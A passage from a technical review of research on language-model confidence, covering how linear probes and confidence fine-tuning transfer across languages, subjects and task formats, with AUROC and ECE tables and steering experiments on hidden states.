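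The choice of layer also matters when interpreting the other studies. Azizian and colleagues' main results come from the last layer, although they report similar results at three-quarters of the network's depth. In five of the six models that Stacey and colleagues checked, signals from middle layers transferred best. A plausible reason is that late layers are already computing the next token, which differs more between tasks than the judgement behind it.

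### The same questions in another language

The best evidence for a shared signal comes from tests across languages. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a linear probe on a model's answers to French questions and applied it to five other languages without retraining. The questions came from translated versions of MKQA (general facts) and an open-ended version of Global-MMLU (academic subjects). The table shows results for Qwen3 8B at the last token of the answer, with figures in brackets for a probe trained on the language being tested.

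| Test language | MKQA: AUROC | Global-MMLU: AUROC | Global-MMLU: ECE | Global-MMLU: model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 27% |
| Spanish | 0.82 (0.83) | 0.74 (0.77) | 0.21 | 26% |
| English | 0.70 (0.78) | 0.72 (0.76) | 0.24 | 40% |
| Polish | 0.73 (0.82) | 0.75 (0.79) | 0.27 | 23% |
| Russian | 0.80 (0.79) | 0.72 (0.80) | 0.42 | 22% |
| Japanese | 0.64 (0.87) | 0.72 (0.79) | 0.31 | 22% |

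The probe keeps most of its ranking ability, even in Russian, which has a different script. It uses a weighted average of all layers, and removing the middle layers reduced its performance most. This fits other evidence that multilingual models represent meaning in their middle layers in a form largely independent of language.

Calibration transfers less well than ranking. Kyriakou and colleagues suggest that ranking declines with linguistic distance, while calibration depends on how much the model's accuracy differs between the two languages. Neither rule fits this table closely. On MKQA, ranking is better for Russian than for English, although English is closer to French. On Global-MMLU, the calibration error is 0.42 for Russian, where accuracy is 5 points below French, but only 0.24 for English, where accuracy is 13 points above French. The rules may hold better across all the language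 pairs the researchers tested.

However, translating a question doesn't change its content. If a probe trained on French has learned that questions about obscure songs are hard, that will also help it in Polish. Good transfer between languages therefore doesn't show that the probe would work on another subject. A score based on sequence probability also did about as well on MKQA without any training. Its AUROC was 0.81 in Spanish, 0.79 in Russian and 0.81 in Japanese, although its calibration was far worse.

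### Training on many benchmarks

If a shared signal exists, training on a wide mixture of questions should reveal it. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained linear probes on seven pooled benchmarks of short factual, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. They then used the probes, without any labels from the new texts, to judge individual claims in long texts that models had written about people, books, cities, films and other subjects.

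Some of the signal transferred, which is encouraging given how different the two settings are. But performance was modest, and for some combinations of probe and subject it was close to chance. The pooled probes were among the best methods on average in Qwen3-8B, but in Gemma and Llama, methods that need no training were often as good or better.

Srey and colleagues also compared 19 kinds of input to a probe. On the original datasets, few inputs did better than raw hidden states, but much of their advantage disappeared on new datasets, especially when the type of question changed. Performance dropped less for simpler summaries, such as how widely the hidden states are spread or the probabilities of the top few tokens. These summaries are defined the same way for every dataset and give a probe fewer dataset-specific features to exploit. More flexible probes generally transferred worse, presumably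 because they can exploit more of those features.

Ha and Vo found that adding output probabilities to the hidden states usually improved transfer but sometimes made it worse. They checked which inputs mattered and found that the probe sometimes gave the output probabilities too little weight compared with the hidden states. As in the three-feature example, a signal that works on every dataset is available, but training on one dataset does little to make the probe rely on it.

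Srey and colleagues had some success with probes that read a claim through a different model from the one that wrote it, and they suggest that the two models can have different architectures. This would be useful in practice, but it weakens the link to self-knowledge, because a signal that can be found using another model could reflect how plausible the claim is rather than what the model that wrote it knows.

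### Between facts, logic and mathematics

The clearest failure comes from *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), which tested five open models with up to 32 billion parameters on three datasets each for factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics. One kind of probe predicts correctness from the model's hidden states before it answers. A second, "distilled" kind also works before the answer, but it is trained to match the confidence of another probe that uses the hidden states after the answer.

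Both kinds of probe transferred to some extent between datasets in the same domain. With 500 training examples, the first kind had an ECE of 0.29 to 0.34, depending on the model, and the distilled kind 0.25 to 0.31. Between domains, the average ECE was 0.60 for the first kind and 0.56 for the distilled kind. More training data didn't help transfer between domains, since the first kind had an ECE of 0.57 with only 25 examples. Kale concludes that models do not appear to have a universal representation of confidence.

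The study's questions were chosen so that between 35% and 65% of the answers were right. Giving every answer a confidence of 50% would therefore produce an ECE of at most 0.15. All the transferred probes did far worse than this, even those transferred within a domain. An ECE near 0.6 means that nearly all of a probe's confidences are close to 0 or 1, unless the probe tends to give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones.

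A probe's calibration could get worse in a new domain even if its ranking of answers stayed the same. When Azizian and colleagues plotted hidden states in two dimensions, most datasets formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small by comparison. A probe's constant b suits the cluster it was trained on. On a distant cluster, w·h + b may be far above zero for every answer, or far below zero for every answer, which would put all the confidences near 1 or all of them near 0. Because the shift is the same for every answer, AUROC would not change, and a few labels from the new domain would correct most of the error. Kale reports only ECE for transfer between domains, so this is only a possibility.

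Ranking does fail in some cases, however, as it did when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied their trivia direction to GSM8K.

Azizian and colleagues tested whether a probe could limit how many wrong answers were accepted on a dataset it wasn't trained on. For each of seven datasets, they trained a probe on the other six and aimed to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers. With the ordinary threshold, the probe accepted 34% on average, but 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. Conformal prediction, which sets the threshold using labelled answers from the training tasks, lowered these figures to 25% and 47%. A stricter version designed for several tasks lowered them to 9% and 23%, but it accepted only 24% of the right answers, less than half as many as the ordinary threshold.

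### One signal or many

The results rule out the simplest hypothesis, that a single direction contains all the information about correctness in a model's hidden states. They fit better with a weak signal shared across kinds of question, alongside stronger signals specific to particular kinds. Sequence probability is a reason to take the shared signal seriously. A model computes it from its hidden states in the same way for every question, and on short answers it holds up better across kinds of question than nearly every trained probe. But it is not a linear function of any one hidden state, so a linear probe could miss it even when the model can easily use it.

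GPT-3's calibration could have generalised without a universal signal, because its training and test questions were all arithmetic. Cohen and colleagues found that sets of mathematics questions share a direction, and that may have been enough for GPT-3. This is only indirect support, though, because their word problems are much more alike than GPT-3's tasks, which included subtraction and naming a prime. The finding also gives no reason to expect confidence training on arithmetic to work for history or medicine.

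If different kinds of question share a signal, a probe's AUROC on an unfamiliar kind should rise as the training data covers more kinds, even when the total amount of data stays the same. If the signals are entirely separate, the AUROC should stay near chance. Ha and Vo's results cover only the step from one training dataset to two. In Llama 2, the AUROC stayed at 0.55 on SWAG, but rose from 0.66 to 0.68 on MMLU and from 0.67 to 0.68 on RACE. These gains are small, and two datasets are too few to tell whether they would continue with more.

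## How far training a model to state its confidence carries over

A model trained to state its confidence can draw on every layer and token position, so its calibration might carry over to new questions even where a linear probe fails. Since the GPT-3 experiments, researchers have trained other models this way on questions far more varied than arithmetic.

### A thousand graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained six open models (LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each) to judge their own answers. The researchers graded the models' answers to about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks and used the grades as labels. When asked whether an answer was correct, the models chose between "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The probability of "ii" served as the confidence, rather than a written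 percentage.

Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000. Which weights the training could change mattered more. On multiple-choice MMLU, a small network reading the frozen model's last layer was enough to beat untrained methods. When models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from options, good results required LoRA adapters, which change the model's internal features. Adapted models trained on multiple-choice questions did better on open-ended questions than the small network did, even when the network was trained on open-ended questions. The adapted models also did about as well on the social sciences, which were almost absent from the training data, as on other subjects, and gave lower confidence to questions that have no answer.

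The small number of examples needed fits the hypothesis that training teaches the model to report uncertainty it already represents. The need for adapters fits this less well but doesn't rule it out. An adapter can collect information that the model already holds at other layers and positions, while the frozen-model network used only the last layer, which Stacey and colleagues later found to be a poor choice for transfer.

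Kapoor and colleagues also tested what the models had learned. They replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect options but kept the original labels, so that only the question could help predict the label. Models trained this way did about as well as the frozen-model network but much worse than models trained on the real answers. Recognising hard questions therefore explains only part of the result.

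Even where confidence training carries over, the model need not be relying on self-knowledge. Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at predicting which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right. We would expect something like this if training instead builds a new predictor of question difficulty. But Mistral is also the stronger model and may have known more of the answers. A model can produce useful confidence estimates by checking whether an answer is true, without representing its own uncertainty or the question's difficulty.

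### From trivia and mathematics to medicine and law

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, ran an experiment closer to the GPT-3 one, in which the models also wrote their confidence as a number. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple choice), GSM8K and TriviaQA. They tested the models on TruthfulQA, medical questions from MetaMedQA and legal questions from LegalBench.

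To make the labels, they sampled ten answers to each question and recorded the share that matched the most common one. They then looked up how often the most common answer was right at that level of agreement, and used this accuracy, plus a little random noise, as the target confidence. If eight of ten answers agree, and answers with that much agreement are right 35% of the time, the target is about 0.35. Unlike the GPT-3 labels, these labels differ between questions of the same type.

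Training on GSM8K cut GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on new GSM8K questions from 0.75 to 0.04. The drop was this large partly because the researchers had removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, which left a large share of hard ones in both the training and test sets. The untrained model was overconfident, so an ECE of 0.75 means that it got at most about a quarter of the test questions right. Learning to state low confidence on every question would have removed most of the error. But AUROC also rose, from 0.53 to 0.76, and lowering confidence on all questions alike can't achieve that.

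The gains on new subjects were much smaller. After training on all three datasets, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on the new datasets fell by 0.03 on average, and its AUROC rose by 0.05. The table also includes models trained on a second task, picking which of two questions they are more likely to answer correctly. All the results are for the confidence scores the model writes when it rates a single answer.

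| Test questions | Measure | Untrained | Trained to rate one answer | Trained to compare two questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| TruthfulQA | ECE | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA | ECE | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench | ECE | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

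On TruthfulQA, training the model to rate a single answer helped its confidence rank right answers above wrong ones but made calibration worse. A change in base rate probably explains this. The model got most of its training questions wrong. On TruthfulQA, the untrained model tended to state confidences around 0.9 and had an ECE of 0.10, which implies that it was right on roughly 80% of the questions or more. If the signal that the readout uses is only evidence of being right, and not a probability, Bayes' theorem predicts that a readout learned on the training questions would be underconfident on TruthfulQA.

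Another difficulty is that Steyvers and colleagues based the labels on the accuracy at each level of agreement, calculated separately for each dataset. A model could therefore learn three mappings from agreement to accuracy and choose between them by recognising the dataset, but it had no such mapping for law or medicine.

In a variant of the experiment, the researchers used the raw level of agreement as the label, without converting it to accuracy. AUROC was about the same or slightly better, but ECE on GSM8K was 0.37 instead of 0.04. The model could therefore rank its answers just as well without accuracy labels, which were needed only to make its stated confidence match its accuracy. This is consistent with Yax and colleagues' finding that trained confidence readily follows a model's consistency.

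### Rating one answer and comparing two

Training on one task did not help with the other. After GPT-4.1-mini was trained only on comparisons, its AUROC for rating single answers fell by 0.02 on average, and its ECE did not change. To test comparisons, the researchers measured how often the model picked the question on which its sampled answers agreed more. On the new subjects, this rate averaged 0.60 before training, 0.58 after training on single ratings and 0.67 after training on comparisons.

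Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned the two tasks as "distinct metacognitive routines" rather than as expressions of one underlying signal. If they are right, this is a serious problem for the GPT-3 hypothesis, because a signal that works for only one way of asking is hardly a general measure of uncertainty.

But a model with a single signal could fail in the same way. Comparison training teaches the model to turn two values of the signal into "Q1" or "Q2". It never shows the model a numerical confidence, so it doesn't teach the model to turn the signal into one. Steyvers and colleagues accept this as the reason calibration did not improve, but find it more surprising that AUROC did not improve either. This is less surprising because the untrained model mostly wrote a few values, such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. If those numbers barely depend on the signal, their AUROC will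 stay low however good the signal is.

The tasks also require confidence at different times. The model rates a single answer after writing it, but chooses between two questions before answering either. An estimate available only after the model answers could help it rate the answer but not choose between the questions.

The failure to transfer between single ratings and comparisons is evidence against the idea that training improves one estimate used in every kind of report. Both kinds of report could still use the same signals. Training on both tasks gave the best scores for single ratings in almost every case, and raised GPT-4.1-mini's comparison score on the new subjects to 0.73. This is some evidence for shared information, although joint training presumably also benefited from having more examples. In Llama-3.1-70B, joint training improved single ratings but lowered the comparison score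 from 0.69 to 0.66.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

The GPT-3 labels and those of Steyvers and colleagues were both average accuracies over groups of answers. Later methods use whether each individual answer was right. *ConfTuner* (2025) takes the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible confidence token and applies a version of the Brier score to them. Writing qₖ for the probability of the token that stands for confidence cₖ, the loss for one answer can be written as

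loss = Σₖ qₖ · (cₖ − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If answers of some kind are right with probability p, the average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence closest to p. No one has to estimate p beforehand.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, used a similar squared-error reward in reinforcement learning. Their models state a confidence, reason, answer, and then state a second confidence. The reward trains the first confidence to match the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the second to match whether that particular answer is right. They trained the models on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, and their tests included three sets from other fields: GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table compares the second confidence with that of the same model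 before this training, when it had learned only the output format.

| Test questions | 7B model: ECE | 7B model: AUROC | 30B model: ECE | 30B model: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
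| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

The 30-billion-parameter model's result on TriviaQA is among the best evidence that models represent their own uncertainty and that this lets calibration generalise. Training on mathematics alone raised the AUROC of its stated confidence on trivia from 0.597 to 0.857. Rules about which mathematics problems are hard would be of little use for trivia, so the model must have begun basing its stated confidence on something it could already compute about trivia questions. This could still be a general estimate of how obscure a fact is rather than the model's own uncertainty, because the study did not compare stated confidence with a predictor that uses only the question.

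SimpleQA is a harder test of calibration because both models got only about 5% of its questions right, compared with about 80% in mathematics. How far should confidence have fallen if the model's signal were only evidence whose meaning stayed fixed? In a calibrated model, a share c of the answers with confidence c is right, so their average squared error is

c(1 − c)² + (1 − c)c² = c(1 − c)

This is also c times the share that is wrong. Averaged over all answers,

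Brier score = share of wrong answers × average confidence on wrong answers

In mathematics, the larger model had a Brier score of 0.115 and was wrong 18.3% of the time, so its average confidence on wrong answers was about 63%. If it had been as confident in its right and wrong answers on SimpleQA as it was in mathematics, its average confidence there would have been about 64%, since nearly all its SimpleQA answers are wrong. Judging by the ECE, the actual average was at most 45%. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives an expected average of 60%, while the actual average was at most 35%.

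Both models therefore lowered their confidence more than fixed evidence can explain, but much less than they should have. GPT-3's confidence rose in a similar way on multi-answer questions. Either the signal was stronger on these facts than in mathematics, or the models also represented this type of question as hard for them.

On GPQA, the smaller model's calibration improved greatly while its AUROC stayed at about 0.585. Nearly all of the gain came from a better overall level of confidence.

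Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, training the confidence stated before reasoning to predict whether one particular answer was correct and the confidence stated after reasoning to predict the average success rate. In the larger model, the swap raised ECE from 0.025 to 0.143 on GPQA and from 0.111 to 0.256 on TriviaQA, while AUROC fell only from 0.731 to 0.725 and from 0.857 to 0.840, respectively. The choice of target therefore affected how closely confidence matched accuracy much more than how well it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. However, the swapped version of the larger model also seems to have used a different training schedule, which may account for some of the difference.

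### What the stated confidence leaves out

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, tested the same transfer from mathematics to factual questions, with less encouraging results. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five sets of factual questions. After training with RLCR, an earlier method that rewards accurate stated confidence, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.105 and an AUROC of 0.857 on mathematics, compared with 0.354 and 0.666 on the factual questions. Before training, its AUROC on the factual questions was 0.580, so only a little of the improvement carried over.

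Finlay and colleagues also tested a version of RLCR, which reached an AUROC of about 0.81 on TriviaQA in both their models. On SimpleQA, however, their RLCR models scored 0.655 and 0.670, very close to the figure in the other study, whose test sets also included many obscure facts and questions that require combining several facts. The two studies therefore disagree less than the TriviaQA result suggests. Confidence training on mathematics seems to carry over well to ordinary trivia but poorly to harder factual questions.

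Ni and colleagues mainly propose a companion calibrator, a small neural network that takes the model's last layer as input and is trained on the same graded answers, while the model is trained only to solve problems. On factual questions, a version trained partly on success rates had an ECE of 0.104, and one trained on individual right and wrong answers had an AUROC of 0.726. Both results were much better than RLCR's.

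This looks like a model that holds a transferable signal and fails to report it, but the comparison supports that only in part. Across the five factual sets, a constant confidence of 35% would have had an average ECE of about 0.13, so 0.104 is not as impressive as it first seems. The probability of the answer's tokens, with no training at all, had an AUROC of 0.717, almost the same as the companion's. Training a model to state its confidence had therefore not even taught it to convey what its output probabilities already showed. (The probabilities came from the model trained only to solve problems, so RLCR training might also have changed the underlying signal.)

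A more direct comparison applied the companion to models that were themselves trained to state confidence. In models trained with DCPO, another reinforcement-learning method, the companion beat the stated confidence on both ECE and AUROC at all three stages of training. With RLCR, it did so early in training but less consistently later. At least in the DCPO models, the hidden states contained information about correctness that the stated confidence left out.

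The companion was trained on answers from every stage of the model's training, including early stages when the model made more mistakes. An otherwise identical network trained only on the finished model's answers had a higher ECE on facts, 0.176. Including more varied mistakes in the training data apparently produces a readout that generalises better.

### Making a model ignorant on purpose

If pretrained models have a general representation of not knowing, a readout trained on one kind of ignorance should be able to recognise another. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) tested something close to this with probes. They took 1,000 easy questions that their models normally answered with over 90% accuracy, and damaged the models using either dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, or unlearning, which trains the model to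 do worse on chosen questions. They fitted a probe to the damaged model's hidden states, then applied it to the intact model on hard science questions from GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

Dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 comparisons with a probe trained on the intact model, and unlearning improved it in 10. The comparisons covered three models, two test sets and probes placed before or after the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, with the probe placed after the answer, dropout cut the ECE from 0.455 to 0.100.

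However, AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.708 in that case. Dropout lowered AUROC in half of the comparisons, and unlearning improved it in only four. Most of the benefit seems to come from lowering confidence overall, since a probe trained almost entirely on right answers tends to output only high numbers. Results on a set of easy questions support this: the dropout probes had a higher ECE there in five of six cases. On GPQA, even the best probe for Llama had a Brier score of 0.227, worse than the 0.186 that a constant equal to the model's accuracy would have scored.

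Hager and colleagues also tried creating uncertainty with ambiguous or unanswerable questions instead of by damaging the model. Probes trained on this aleatoric uncertainty did not help with questions that the model got wrong through ignorance. That fits the evidence from Ahdritz and colleagues that hidden states distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. But the experiment trained only probes, so it doesn't show that a model would use the distinction when stating its confidence.

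### Changing the hidden states

Transfer can only suggest where a model's stated confidence comes from, and few studies have intervened on hidden states to test whether it depends on an internal signal. The most thorough of these, by Kumaran and colleagues, mainly used Google's Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. They had not trained the model to state confidence, but its stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

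The prompt contained a question and Gemma's answer, followed by a line break and then a request for a confidence. Because a model of this kind reads only backwards, its hidden state at the line break cannot depend on the request that comes later. Kumaran and colleagues intervened at that position in several ways:

- They added a direction that separates high from low stated confidence. This raised or lowered the confidence that Gemma stated, most strongly at layers 21 to 25.
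- They scrambled the answer's tokens, which reduced the stated confidence to its lowest level, and then restored the original hidden state at the line break alone. Much of the original confidence returned.
- They replaced the hidden state with one from a different question. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence, while one from another high-confidence question had much less effect.

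The same interventions had almost no effect one token later. At the position where Gemma reports its confidence, they worked only at later layers, as we would expect if the model stores an estimate after the answer and then retrieves it. The changes also stayed within the normal variation of hidden states, which avoids the problem Che and Li found when steering known-entity features.

Another test supports this order of events. With a short prompt, preventing the final position from reading the line break changed the stated confidence in about 21% of cases. Preventing it from reading the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than a control did. So Gemma mostly did not compute its confidence afresh when asked. Interventions just before the answer had no effect, which suggests the estimate concerns the finished answer. That would help explain why Steyvers and colleagues saw so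 little transfer between rating an answer and choosing a question before answering.

The result held for Qwen 2.5 7B, and for Gemma on mathematics and MMLU. Restoring and swapping hidden states also worked in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. Disrupting this one position had little effect there, apparently because the written reasoning contained the same information.

This is good evidence that stated confidence can depend on a representation the model forms without being asked, but not yet that the representation is of correctness. Kumaran and colleagues found their steering direction by comparing high and low stated confidence. They measured how the interventions changed stated confidence, but not whether it stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A probe could decode correctness at the same position, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information when it states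 its confidence.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* gives a reason to take that gap seriously. It found nearly orthogonal directions for accuracy and stated confidence in a base model. The two could still share information that a single pair of directions misses, so the researchers also compared sets of ten directions for each. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with 79 degrees for random sets. Stated confidence in this model therefore seems largely separate from the signal that predicts accuracy, much as Lin and colleagues supposed for GPT-3 before it was trained to state its confidence. However, this model rated its confidence before attempting the problem, whereas Gemma rated a finished answer.

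The same study steered stated confidence with a direction computed only from mathematics problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering could lower average stated confidence on MMLU from 19% to 4% or raise it to 76%, and it worked about as well on TriviaQA. In Qwen2.5-7B, the range on MMLU was only 58% to 69%. At least in some models, then, one direction controls stated confidence across subjects, so a readout learned in one subject could use the same output mechanism in another. But the largest added vectors were three-quarters as long as a typical hidden state, so they may have pushed the model well outside its normal range.

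The researchers then connected the two directions. For each mathematics problem, they used a probe to estimate the model's chance of success and steered the model until its stated confidence was close to that estimate. This cut the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama and from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral 7B. Because the researchers made the connection themselves, the result shows what a model could report if training connected its accuracy signal to its stated confidence, but not that training does this.

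In a related experiment, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used steering to change behaviour instead of stated confidence. Steering moved the rate at which Gemma 3 27B declined to answer from 66.5% to 7.0%. The researchers built the steering direction from the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining, so some of the effect may come from directly promoting or suppressing the option to decline.

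None of these interventions used a confidence-trained model, so apparently nobody has yet run the deletion test on one. If the hypothesis is right, removing the correctness direction from such a model should sharply lower the AUROC of its stated confidence on both familiar and new questions. If training built a difficulty predictor instead, removing the features for topic, operation and question type should cause most of the drop in AUROC.
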